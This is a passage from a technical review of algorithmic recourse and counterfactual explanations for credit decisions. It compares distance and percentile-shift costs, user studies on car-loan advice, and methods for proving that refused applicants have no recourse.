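Personal weights repair the other faults only in part:

- Separate weights for increases and decreases would deal with direction.
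- A weight can reflect where a person stands now, which is good enough for small changes, but it can't make the second $5,000 harder than the first.
- No weight on a single feature can represent overtime and an evening course competing for the same hours, or tell a raise from extra shifts.
- A weight can make every month of waiting expensive, but not express a deadline, where five months are acceptable and six are useless.

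Budde and colleagues found that programs with personal weights still sometimes recommended the changes a person liked least, since a high weight doesn't rule a change out. Excluding a feature takes a hard limit, and hard limits can leave people with no advice at all. On a simulated loan data set, they ran a grid search that was given full information about how the features affected one another and had to produce realistic profiles. It found working advice for 95.9% of people when they could change all four of income, savings, loan amount and loan duration, for 53.9% when each person could change only two of the four, chosen at random, and for 22% when they could change only one.

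The average cost of the advice that the search did find rose only from 0.057 to 0.077, so the limits would seem hardly to matter to anyone who looked at cost alone. The preferences were drawn at random, not collected from real borrowers, so the percentages don't indicate how many actual people would get no advice. They do show why a lender may prefer not to ask borrowers about their preferences.

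### Where distance still makes sense

These objections don't apply when distance is used to find mistakes in a person's data. Wachter and colleagues observe that a company may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, who would have to check them all without knowing which ones mattered. A counterfactual points them to one entry, and it doesn't matter how hard that entry would be to change in real life. Budde and colleagues agree that counterfactuals without a causal model are mainly useful for auditing a system. Distance is an imperfect guide even here, because using it assumes that errors are usually small, but a clerk who drops a zero turns $300,000 into $30,000.

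For advice, the most promising defence is to offer several explanations and let the person choose. The applicant knows whether the employer has shifts to offer and whether the contract will last, and can choose without telling the lender either. A program can find several explanations by rerunning the search, by ruling out changes already used or, as Karimi and colleagues describe, by requiring each new explanation to lie outside a ball around every earlier one. The ball is defined by a distance, so the scale still affects what the person sees. If a lender's customers vary widely, the raise and the wait might fall inside one ball, and the program would offer only one of them.

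Barocas and colleagues also consider tools that let people try out changes for themselves, such as the credit score simulator already offered by Credit Karma, an American company. They suggest that a varied set of explanations could serve as starting points, so that people don't give up after a few small adjustments around a single starting point. But they are unsure whether lenders would agree to offer such tools. Two options already reveal how the invented lender trades income against time in the job. All four would reveal the relative weight of every feature, which a firm that wants to keep its model secret is unlikely to disclose.

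A list of options also helps only if it includes the uncomfortable ones. Barocas and colleagues' worry that easy changes can hide the influence of something like race applies to counterfactual explanations in general, and they add that such advice may persuade people that they controlled the outcome. A cost function that better reflects effort makes this worse. Plain l_1 distance put a clean record as close to the applicant as a degree, which was absurd as advice but did bring up the old default. A cost function that matched the applicant's effort perfectly would always recommend the raise or the wait, and the applicant might never learn that removing the default alone would have changed the decision.

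The official commentary on the US credit regulation, which Barocas and colleagues quote, instead lets lenders choose the reasons in a refusal notice by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the threshold. Suppose those people earn $29,000 and have been in their jobs for a little over 11 months, on average, and that 40% have a degree and 10% have defaulted.

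| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points near the threshold | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 5.8 | none |
| Time in the job | 2 | 1.9 | none |
| Degree | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Past default | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The default comes first and the lack of a degree second. Income and time in the job, the only things the applicant could easily change, don't appear. This method compares points, so units aren't a problem, and it shows what counted against the applicant.

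However, the reasons for a refusal can be poor advice on how to reverse it. Cheon and colleagues trained a simple linear-type model on home-equity credit data and listed the four most important features for each refused person, using SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among its features. In 77.3% of cases, no change to a single listed feature could have reversed the decision. A lender that sends only the reasons may therefore leave the applicant without advice on how to get approved.

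In the same experiment, 41% of those refused could have got the loan by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change two or more together, and 22.2% could not have got it by any change open to them. Cheon and colleagues use a small made-up data set to show how this can happen even with an accurate model. Among people under 60, those with large savings mostly repay, and the model approves them. Among people aged 60 or over, most do not repay with or without savings, so the model refuses everyone in that group, however much they save.

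Cheon and colleagues propose withholding the explanation from people in this position and alerting the developers or a regulator instead, which would spare these people false hope. But someone whose age decided the outcome has an especially strong reason to contest it, and needs to know that age was the reason.

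## A test with 362 people who wanted a car loan

Researchers can find out whether people prefer nearer counterfactuals by asking them, but for years few did. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 117 papers, which together proposed 100 methods. Only 36 of the papers included a user study, just 25 tested the method they proposed with users, and 7 compared it with another method. Keane and colleagues knew of no study showing which distance measure matches how far apart two cases seem to people.

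Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether people accept and act on the counterfactual closest to their own situation, as most of these methods assume.

### A rule that refused everyone

A recruiting company found 362 people in Japan who had paid jobs, earned less than ¥10 million a year (about $70,000) and had no loans of any kind. The researchers describe them as interested in a car loan, but the screening question only asked whether they planned to buy a car, and people with no date in mind still qualified. Each received ¥100, about 70 US cents.

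The participants imagined asking a bank for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and filled in a profile that an AI system would supposedly assess. It had 16 items:

- home: in Tokyo or elsewhere, owned or rented
- education
- job: public or private employer, rank, years of service, years in management, daily working hours, daily hours of telework, number of side jobs
- experience: any change of job, work abroad, study abroad, best score in an English test
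- use of the Facebook and LinkedIn apps

Two weeks later they all learned that the bank had refused them. The researchers had decided this in advance, using an undisclosed rule that refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income. Someone who earned ¥4.5 million asked for ¥1.5 million, which required an income of ¥6 million. On their actual income, they could have borrowed ¥1.125 million.

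Tominaga and colleagues drew the advice from the profiles of real people, the 3,683 respondents who disclosed their income in the team's June 2023 survey of 4,057 employees. For each participant, they selected people who earned enough to pass the rule. They excluded profiles that would have required the participant to do something impossible, such as lose a degree or undo a period of work abroad. Each plan compared the participant's profile with an "ideal" one and showed the differences in green.

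Every participant rated five plans. One had the fewest possible changes, and one had the smallest total change. The researchers picked the other three at random, so that people would see long distances as well as short ones. The plans had between one and 14 changes.

### Becoming company president, at a distance of 1

Sparsity was the number of changes, as usual. For proximity, the researchers divided each change by the range of its item, so that going from the lowest option to the highest counted as 1, and added up the results. An item with no natural order, such as the type of employer, counted as 1 if it differed. The formula gives these distances:

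| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Employee to supervisor | 0.11 |
| 1–3 years of service, up from less than 1 | 0.2 |
| 20 years of service or more, up from 10–20 | 0.2 |
| Starting to use LinkedIn | 1 |
| High school to doctorate | 1 |
| Employee to company president | 1 |

Most people could start using LinkedIn this evening. The experiment therefore tested a typical scaled distance, with the usual faults, and a cost that matched effort better might have predicted the answers better. (Some distances printed in the paper don't fit the formula. Going from junior college to university should count as 0.25, but the paper gives 0.40.)

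### The ratings

Participants rated whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out to get the loan. Both ratings used a seven-point scale from "Strongly no" to "Strongly yes". Participants also gave their reasons in their own words and marked any change that was impossible for them.

This produced 1,810 evaluations. The researchers removed 72 because the plan included a change that the participant had marked as impossible, and analysed the other 1,738. The share removed, 4%, is surprisingly small, since some plans included becoming president of one's company. Some participants may have misread the form, on which "yes" meant that a change was impossible.

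The researchers then fitted curves relating the ratings to distance, with a separate baseline and slope for each participant. In the table, F compares the variation the curve explains with random variation, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if distance made no difference.

| Question | Distance | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanation? | sparsity | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reasonable explanation? | proximity | 0.89 | 0.347 |
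| Would you do it? | sparsity | 18.46 | below 0.001 |
| Would you do it? | proximity | 20.81 | below 0.001 |

On average, participants found near plans no more reasonable as explanations than far ones. Their willingness to act on a plan was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the distance grew, and soon levelled off. The paper doesn't give the distance at which this happened.

The average ratings were also low, at about 3.3 for the explanation and 2.6 for willingness to act, where 4 is neutral. The curve for willingness to act may have flattened partly because people who have already said "no" to a plan with six changes can't rate one with twelve much lower.

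### "That's it?"

The comments help explain why distance didn't affect acceptance. When a plan differed from someone's profile in only one small way, the refusal could look absurd. One participant, whose plan was to telework two to four hours a day instead of up to two, wrote "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest rating. Another wrote "That's it?" about a plan to move from junior college to university. A university degree takes years, but the lack of one seemed trivial to this person as the only reason for refusing a car loan.

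Some people found the explanation more convincing when the differences were large. A participant whose plan had ten changes, including a rise from employee to president, commented "The career is too different" and gave it a 7. Another, also with ten changes, wrote "I realize how much I'm not enough". An applicant might well accept such an explanation without getting useful advice from it.

The average can therefore be flat even when participants react in opposite ways. The fitted models support this, because the effect of distance on acceptance varied between participants by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

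The comments about willingness to act are closer to the assumption behind distance measures. One participant, much like the invented loan applicant, needed to go from less than a year of service to between one and three years, and wrote, "All I have to do is wait a little." Another would have worked longer hours "in a heartbeat". People who refused the long plans mentioned time, money and the number of tasks. One of them, whose plan had 11 changes, wrote, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan."

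Tominaga and colleagues conclude that programs should set a firm upper limit on the distance of the plans they offer. This would spare people long lists of changes that few would attempt. But it would also leave some people with no plan, and because the curve is flat, there is little reason to prefer a plan just under the limit to one just over it.

### How far to trust the answers

Participants said what they would do to get an imaginary loan, and the study did not check whether they followed through. Saying that you would work longer hours is easier than working them. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not hold in other settings, and that all the participants were Japanese. Attitudes to changing jobs or working late may well differ in other countries.

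A bigger problem is that the researchers left income out of the profile. They did so because the refusals depended entirely on income, and every plan would otherwise have recommended earning more. As a result, none of the 16 items affected the decision. The form told participants that the ideal profile would have got them the loan, but a participant who adopted it and kept the same income would have been refused again. The person who wrote "Almost same" about telework was right to be suspicious. Actual counterfactuals of a lender's model would change features that affect its decisions, so people might judge the nearest ones more favorably.

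The form also presented all five plans, including the three random ones, as AI proposals "with minimal change costs". Someone who read that 11 changes were the minimum needed may have felt further from a loan than they were, which could have affected both ratings.

Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025), in *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, have since proposed a function that selects features by their relevance to the decision criteria, which should help with small changes that look arbitrary. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2026), in *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響*, report another car loan experiment, in which they asked 534 people whether they accepted the refusal before showing them any plan. People who rejected the decision at first found the plan less reasonable and less feasible. Ratings of a plan therefore partly measure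 how people feel about the refusal, which no distance between profiles can capture.

### Feeding aliens

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) provides the best evidence in favour of the closest counterfactual, from a game in which players ran a zoo for aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the alien pack grew or shrank depending on the diet. Players weren't told the rule, which was that more of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the diet included one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second round, players saw which choices would have led to a better result.

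Half the players saw the counterfactual closest to their own choice. The others saw only "plausible" ones, meaning combinations that occurred in the model's training data. These were often further from the player's choice. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to teach players more, because they would show what typical diets looked like.

They recruited 100 people online, paid them $4 each, with a bonus for the best ten, and kept 74 after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave the same answers throughout. The 40 players with the closest counterfactuals did better than the 34 with plausible ones. The difference became statistically significant only in the last two rounds, so a longer game would have been a better test. The two groups rated the feedback about equally helpful, with averages of 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5. The group that did better was no better at naming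 the plants that mattered.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility doesn't help newcomers to an alien world because they don't know which diets are typical there. A counterfactual close to the player's own choice may also be easier to understand, and the feeling of a near miss may encourage players to try harder. Kuhl and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

### Learning a rule and following advice

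Changing a diet in the alien zoo takes a few clicks whether the change is one leaf or six, so distance there doesn't measure effort. The closest counterfactual helps only because it is informative. A loan applicant, however, has to carry out the change, which may take months.

Suppose the invented lender shows the applicant a typical successful customer, who scores 18, earns $45,000, has been in the job for four years, has a degree and has never defaulted. The applicant can't tell which of the four differences mattered. "With six more months in the job, you would have had the loan" identifies one feature and shows that the applicant came close. A player who gets feedback six times can work out a rule from small comparisons like this one, but an applicant who gets a single letter learns only one fact about the rule, and whether that fact is useful depends on the applicant's job.

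The best distance can therefore differ even for the same person, depending on what they want from the explanation. A small change is useful for learning the rule, even if it would be hard to make. But someone who wants to know whether the refusal was reasonable may find such a change unconvincing, as some of the Japanese participants did. Keane and colleagues mention a series of studies by researchers in Ulm, Germany, in which people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one.

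Actionability, or whether a person can make the change at all, is separate from distance. Kirfel and Liefgreen (2021), in *What If (and How ...)?*, concluded that actionability shapes how people perceive counterfactual explanations. Their study also used a loan case, but Tominaga and colleagues point out that its explanations didn't use the participants' own profiles. Tominaga and colleagues did use participants' own profiles, but they left out features that people can't change, such as gender and birthplace, so their experiment can't show how much actionability matters. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, argue that actionability is a primary need of people affected by automated decisions.

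The explanation people prefer does not necessarily lead to a better outcome. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked people to act as career counsellors for students an algorithm had rejected for an internship. The counsellors read the refusal letter and chose courses for the student to take before applying again. They also had the course timetable, which the algorithm did not have.

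Some letters contained a counterfactual and others only listed the features that had counted most, as American credit notices do. Students got in about equally often with either letter. When the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, students got in sooner with the list, because most counsellors who had a counterfactual focused more on getting the student in than on speed. With two counterfactuals, more students got in, but under that timetable they still got in later than with the list. In all three experiments, the counsellors liked the list least.

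## Percentile shifts as a cost, in audits of credit models

Advice to a refused applicant depends on which changes the person can make and how hard each change is. Ustun and colleagues use constraints to rule out changes the person can't make. Instead of using distance, they measure the cost of the other changes by the shift in rank, meaning how many other people a change would move the applicant past.

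### Finding the cheapest allowed action

The user of the method first lists the changes a person can make to each feature, which together form the action set. For example, the number of credit cards can fall from 5 to 3 but not to half a card.

For a linear model, finding the cheapest combination of these changes is an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It works as follows:

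1. For each changeable feature, the program lists possible changes on a grid and computes the cost of each in advance.
2. Every listed change gets a switch that is on or off, and at most one switch per feature can be on.
3. The chosen changes, multiplied by the model's weights, must supply the missing points.
4. A solver finds the cheapest combination that does so.

Suppose the invented applicant could add $2,500 or $5,000 of income, three or six months in the job, and a degree. Each feature can also stay unchanged, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and 15 of them supply the missing point. The solver can discard whole groups of combinations at once, and on the paper's credit models it took less than a tenth of a second per person.

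The solver takes a table of costs as input, so the costs can follow almost any formula. The second $5,000 can cost more than the first, which no l_p distance allows. A coarse grid may miss the lowest-cost change, but Ustun and colleagues prove that the solver will still find recourse whenever it exists, as long as the grid includes the largest allowed change in each direction.

The solver can also prove that a person has no recourse. Suppose the applicant could get a raise of at most $2,000, needs the money within three months and has no time for a degree. The raise adds at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points and the wait at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, for a total of 0.9, but the applicant needs 1. An ordinary search that finds no working change doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have missed one.

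The proof depends on the limits. If the applicant could get $3,000 more, the total would be 1.1 and the proof would fail. Without any limits, a linear model with even one changeable feature gives everyone recourse on paper, since a large enough change in that feature can outweigh the others. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, to avoid wrongly concluding that someone has no recourse, and use the cost to identify absurd changes, such as a raise from $50,000 to $1 million. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) finds the same dependence on limits in models that predict from a handful of examples supplied with each query.

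### The flipset

To give a person a choice, the program solves the problem, bars the combination of features it has just used, and solves again. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset. For one person whom a credit card model had refused, the options were:

- a latest payment of $790, up from nothing
- a latest payment of $515 and one more month with a zero balance
- three more months with a zero balance
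- a latest payment of $775 and one fewer month of low spending
- a latest payment of $500, one more month with a zero balance and one fewer month of low spending

The fourth option saves $15 compared with the first but requires an extra change, which hardly seems worth it. The procedure bars only the exact combinations it has already used, so it can still list larger combinations that contain them. If it kept running, it would eventually offer the invented applicant a degree plus a raise, although the degree alone is enough.

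Ustun and colleagues warn that a person can follow a listed option exactly and still be denied if a feature not on the list changes unfavorably in the meantime. They also warn that advice does harm when it gets a loan for someone who then can't repay it, so they suggest keeping only the actions that are also likely to improve repayment.

### Two costs based on rank

A person's percentile on a feature is the share of the population at or below their value. Write Q for the percentile before a change and Q′ for the percentile after it. For audits, Ustun and colleagues propose the maximum percentile shift:

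cost = the largest |Q′ − Q| among the features

If the lowest-cost action has a cost of 0.25, every action that would change the model's decision moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. The same audit can also show how many people would lose recourse under different limits on how far a feature can move. For example, the number of people whose cost exceeds 0.5 is the number who would lose recourse if nobody could move a feature by more than 50 percentiles.

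For flipsets they propose the total log-percentile shift, which makes a climb harder near the top. One way to derive it is to let the price of each small step be inversely proportional to the share of people still ahead. A step of size dq at percentile q then costs dq / (1 − q), which is five times as much at the 90th percentile as at the 50th. Adding up the steps from Q to Q′ gives

cost = ln((1 − Q) / (1 − Q′)), summed over the features

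Halving the share of people ahead always costs ln 2, or 0.69, wherever the person starts.

| Move | Share ahead, before and after | Maximum shift | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th to 55th percentile | 50%, 45% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 90th to 95th | 10%, 5% | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 98th to 99th | 2%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 99th to 100th | 1%, 0% | 0.01 | infinite |

The paper prints the fraction inverted, as (1 − Q′) / (1 − Q). Its logarithm is negative for every upward move, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile has a cost of −0.69, and minimising the printed formula would favour the largest upward moves. Using the reciprocal fixes this for upward moves but not for downward ones. Reducing a loan from the 50th percentile to the 40th would then have a cost of −0.18, and larger reductions would have even lower costs, which breaks Ustun and colleagues' own rule that a larger change should never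 have a lower cost.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022) fix the sign by taking absolute values and add a matching term, |ln(Q′ / Q)|, which gives changes near the bottom of the ranking a high cost too. Moving from the 5th percentile to the 10th then costs 0.75, and moving from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.20. Under the corrected formula of Ustun and colleagues, the first move costs only 0.05, half as much as the second. The two formulas give opposite answers on whether a small step up is easy or hard for the poorest people, and the ranking itself gives no basis for choosing between them.

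Salazar and colleagues' cost function is symmetric, so moving up five percentiles costs the same as moving back down. They state that moving from the 90th percentile to the 95th costs more than moving from the 90th to the 80th, but their formula gives 0.75 for the first move and 0.81 for the second.

### The applicant's raise and wait, in percentiles

Suppose that, among the lender's customers, earning $5,000 more would move the applicant from the 40th to the 50th percentile of income, and six more months in the job would move them from the 20th to the 26th percentile of job tenure. Suppose also that each percentile rises evenly over its range.

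| Change | Maximum shift | Log cost |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more income | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Six more months in the job | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| $1,875 more income and 3.75 more months | 0.0375 | 0.11 |

Under the log cost, waiting is the lowest-cost action. The maximum shift, like l_infinity, is minimized by spreading the change across features, so that each moves 3.75 percentiles. This is acceptable in an audit, which needs only the value of the cost, but as advice it would give the person two tasks when one would be enough.

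The two measures also disagree on the diabetes data that Salazar and colleagues used to compare methods. A version of their program that changes few features had an average maximum shift of 65 percentiles, against 47 for the ordinary version, but its log cost was much lower, at 2.95 against 6.65.

Percentile shifts are the same whether job time is recorded in years or months, because the unit doesn't affect anyone's rank. Dividing by the MAD also removes the effect of units, but ranks stay the same even if a lender records income on a logarithmic scale. With percentile shifts, a $700 raise can also count differently for someone earning $1,200 a month and someone earning $8,000, which answers one of Beretta's objections to l_p distance.

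Percentile shifts still give misleading costs for yes/no features. If 30% of the lender's customers have a degree, getting one moves the applicant from the 70th percentile to the 100th, a shift of 0.30. If only 3% have one, the shift is 0.03, which is smaller than the 0.0375 in the table, so the program would recommend getting a degree. The maximum shift therefore assigns lower costs to rarer achievements. The log cost has the opposite fault. A degree always puts a person at the top of the ranking, so the cost of getting one is infinite.

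*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), a method for training credit and other models so that refused people have recourse, uses mid-ranks, which count only half of the people who share a value. Every yes/no change then shifts a person by exactly 50 percentiles. Gaining a degree and erasing a default therefore cost the same, as they do under l_p distance, unless a constraint rules out erasing the default. The log cost with mid-ranks is more sensible, at 1.47 for a degree that 30% of people have and 3.54 for one that 3% have.

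Percentile shifts have a similar problem with financial features when many people have a value of zero. In a census data set that Hossain and colleagues use, an older program that smooths the ranking into a continuous curve gives a cost of only 0.0003 for raising capital gains from 0 to 1, so almost anyone can seem to have recourse at almost no cost. Their model appeared to offer recourse to 99.9% of people in that data set, and they exclude the result from their comparison. Mid-ranks err in the other direction. If 90% of people had no capital gains, the first dollar would move a person from the 45th percentile to above the 90th.

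### Regularisation, missing young borrowers, and sex

Ustun and colleagues used the maximum percentile shift as the cost in three audits of credit models. They solved the integer program for each refused person in a sample and recorded how many had recourse and at what cost.

The first audit examined a routine decision in building a model, how strongly to regularise it. It used records of 30,000 credit card customers to compare logistic regressions, which are linear models that turn a score into a probability, trained with nine strengths of l_1 regularisation. This is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and a stronger penalty sets more of them to zero, so the model uses fewer features. The strength hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect recourse. With a weak penalty everyone had recourse. As the penalty grew, the share with recourse fell, and the median cost for those who still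 had it rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A cost of 0.39 means that a person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles.

Rerunning the audit with different action sets showed why some people had no recourse. The model used a feature that recorded whether a person had ever been overdue on a payment, much like the invented lender's entry for any past default. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that covers only recent history. This would give people recourse without anyone having to estimate their effort.

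The second audit simulated a known problem in American credit scoring, where young adults are scarce in the data because they have had little credit. One model was trained on 112,500 borrowers and the other on the same group without the 14,380 people under 35. Both approved the top 10%. Among young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The gap was smaller for other ages.

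The weights in the paper's appendix suggest how this happened. A payment 30 to 59 days late counts against a person about as much as being 13 years younger under the full model, but only seven years younger under the biased model. Age matters more in the biased model relative to the things a person can change, so a young applicant has to change them more to make up for it.

The third audit compared men and women in a German data set of 1,000 borrowers. The model did not use sex as an input. Ustun and colleagues found that the cost of recourse could still differ between men and women who had the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. This can happen because two people can reach the same score with different features, and one may have more room to change theirs.

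This audit is the weakest of the three, since splitting 1,000 people by sex, outcome and risk leaves small groups. The paper's matched pair is also not very well matched, since one applicant wants $7,432 and the other $15,857. One of the options for the smaller loan is to borrow $912 over seven months instead and get a telephone. The constraints allow this, but it would not give an applicant the $7,432 they need.

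*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) studies disparities in recourse and measures effort by distance and by the number of changed features, so percentile costs have not become the standard even for audits.

### Advice to pay late

For the second audit, Ustun and colleagues also print flipsets for a typical 28-year-old. One of the four options under the full model includes having one more payment that is 60 to 89 days late. Other changes on the list are a twelfth credit line and a slightly higher balance on existing ones. (The caption puts the two models' lists in the wrong order, but its count of options fits the headings.)

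The cause is a combination of the model's weights and the action set, which nobody checked against each other. The model gives each payment 60 to 89 days late a weight of +0.85, as much as being 22 years older. Fitted models can produce such weights when several features overlap, and this one has three separate counts of late payments. The action set lets this count change to any value from 0 to 2, so the solver found a permitted change that raised the score.

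The percentile cost did not rule out paying late as a way to qualify, and may have favored it. If 95% of borrowers have no late payments and 4% have exactly one, going from none to one is a shift of only 4 percentiles, the same as for an equally rare qualification. A late payment raises an applicant's score about two and a half times as much in the full model as in the biased one, so some of the difference between 0.14 and 0.66 may come from young adults who could qualify by paying late.

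The option on the same list that reduces the count of payments 30 to 59 days late from 1 to 0 has a different fault, because a person can't take back a late payment and can only wait for the record to drop off. In the German model, missed payments are similarly marked as changeable and given a weight in the applicant's favour.

Constraints written by hand therefore need the same scrutiny as the model. A rule that the number of late payments can only go up would have blocked the erasure but allowed the advice to pay late, and a rule that it can only go down would have done the reverse. The safest choice is to treat the count as immutable, which leaves some people with fewer options or none.

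### A rank is not one person's effort

Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their costs assume a shift of one percentile is equally hard in every feature. They suggest that an expert could correct this by specifying how hard each feature is to change relative to a baseline feature. The idea of learning such weights from people's comparisons came later.

Even with good weights, an applicant's percentile rank depends on who else is in the lender's file. Suppose a second lender has the same income distribution but customers who change jobs often, so that many have held their current job for 12 to 18 months. Waiting the same six months might take the applicant from the 20th percentile to the 35th. The log cost of waiting rises from 0.08 to 0.21, so the raise, still at 0.18, becomes the better advice. The two lenders with different MADs disagreed in the same way.

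Percentile shifts also measure time poorly. Six more months in a job move a newcomer past many people and someone with 20 years of tenure past hardly any, though both wait equally long. For income, it makes sense in principle that the measure depends on the starting point, but the number of people in an income range is a poor guide to how hard that range is to cross. For example, an employer with a fixed pay scale may raise everyone's salary by $5,000 in the same month, and the same raise can produce different percentile shifts for employees at different incomes.

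The percentile cost is therefore best suited to comparing models. If one model requires a median shift of 39 percentiles and another only 20, for the same people under the same constraints, the first probably requires more effort from them, even if no individual's effort matches their percentile shift. For a single applicant choosing between seeking a raise and waiting, the difference between 0.08 and 0.18 is a much less reliable guide.

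### Proving that no allowed change exists

Proving that a person has no recourse requires the constraints but no cost function, and research on such proofs has moved well beyond the original program. The method in *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) lists every point the person could reach under the constraints and checks the model's decision on each. If every decision is a denial, the person has no recourse. The method works for any kind of model whose features take a limited number of values.

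The constraints were only those that hold for everybody, such as that a person gets older as their account history gets longer. The table gives the share of refused people who had no recourse.

| Data set | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, 5,842 people | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit, 1,000 people | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 120,268 people | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

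On the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest (another method that combines decision trees) predict about equally well, so a lender could spare many applicants a refusal they could not reverse by choosing XGBoost. Real people face more limits than the audit includes, so the true shares of such applicants are probably higher. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such an audit to flag harmful models, but never to certify that a model is safe. A lender is also unlikely to notice the problem by itself, because the people it always refuses never get to show that they would have repaid.

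For comparison, Kothari and colleagues ran the method of Ustun and colleagues with constraints on single features but not on links between features. It gave impossible advice to about 41% of the people the linear model refused, on both the home-equity and the Give Me Some Credit data. With only simple constraints on the home-equity data, 99% of people seemed to have recourse. The integer program can include some constraints that link features, but someone has to identify them and write them in.

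Checking people one at a time also misses those who have not applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) proves that whole groups of people cannot change their predictions. It uses Farkas' lemma, a classical result: a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is a contradiction. For the applicant with at most $2,000 and three months, multiply the limit on income (in thousands of dollars) by 0.2 and the limit on job time (in years) by 2. Adding the results shows that the applicant can gain at most 0.9 points, which contradicts the requirement of at least 1. The same weights work for everyone with the same limits who scores below 7.1, so one calculation covers them all.

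Lawless and colleagues divided the home-equity data into 155 groups by features that people can't change. Checking only the people in the training data suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but their proofs showed that this was true of only 54.2%. Their method needs only the model and its constraints, not data about people, so outsiders can use it on a published scoring system. They tried it on Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool, which has 37 features, and allowed every part of a person's criminal record to change. Two groups defined by age and sex could still never score as low-risk. Ustun and colleagues had raised this case years earlier, arguing that a defendant should be able to change such a prediction by having a clean record, since otherwise age alone decides it.

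The method works only for linear models. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) covers any model and continuous features by drawing allowed actions at random. If 299 draws all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the allowed actions would work. This is weaker than a proof that none would, because a person who knows of a rare action that works could still take it. One of the paper's demonstrations uses this test to look for predictions that people cannot change in a recidivism model.

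When constraints are set by hand, an auditor can rerun the test with one removed and see how many people become unstuck, or run it under several rival sets and look for people who are stuck under all of them. If two experts disagree about whether late payments can change, they can still agree on the people who are stuck under both assumptions.

Hossain and colleagues measure cost in percentile shifts when proving whether a refused person has a change within a budget of 10 or 20 percentiles. They usually sum the shifts rather than take the largest, reasoning that earning more and owing less is harder than doing either alone. An exact program settled the question for 35,009 refused people, taking one to four seconds each, and left one person undecided. Under models trained with their method, 79% had a change within the budget. A much faster check found one for 57%, but it can't prove that no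 change exists, so the remaining 43% would include many people who do have recourse.

When an audit sets a budget, the cost acts as a constraint, so any faults in it carry over into the proof that a person has no recourse. If the limit were 5 percentiles in total, the invented applicant would count as having no recourse, because waiting is a shift of 6 percentiles, even though the applicant would only have to stay in the same job until the autumn.

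## Costs that allow for features changing together

Percentile shifts, like l_p distances, count the change in each feature separately, but one decision can change several features at once. Suppose the invented applicant learns that $5,000 more income would have been enough, and gets it by changing employers. The lender counts years in the current job, so that number drops from 1 to 0 on the first day of the new job. The score is now 7 + 0 − 1 = 6, a point lower than before.

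A new job would have to pay $40,000 just to keep the score at 7. To bring it to 8, the job would have to pay:

| Months in the new job | Pay needed for a loan |
|---|---|
| 0 | $45,000 |
| 3 | $42,500 |
| 6 | $40,000 |
| 12 | $35,000 |

If the applicant stayed in the old job at $30,000, they would qualify after six months. Moving to a job at $35,000 delays the loan by half a year, even though the statement about $5,000 was true. Researchers have tried to account for such links between features by using correlations in the data set, paths through the data from one person to another, and causal models.

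### Prices from correlations

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, objected that earlier methods often suggested unrealistic actions because they paid too little attention to correlations and to outliers. Their cost has one part for each. The part for correlations is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure in statistics:

distance = √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

Here d is the list of changes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. For two features it comes to

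distance² = (z_1² − 2r × z_1 × z_2 + z_2²) / (1 − r²)

where z_1 and z_2 are the changes in standard deviations and r is the correlation. Suppose that the standard deviation at the lender is $10,000 for income and two years for job time. Suppose also that r is 0.6, so customers with longer tenure tend to earn more.

| Change | Distance if r were 0 | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more income | 0.50 | 0.63 |
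| Six more months in the job | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| New job at $45,000 | 1.58 | 2.30 |

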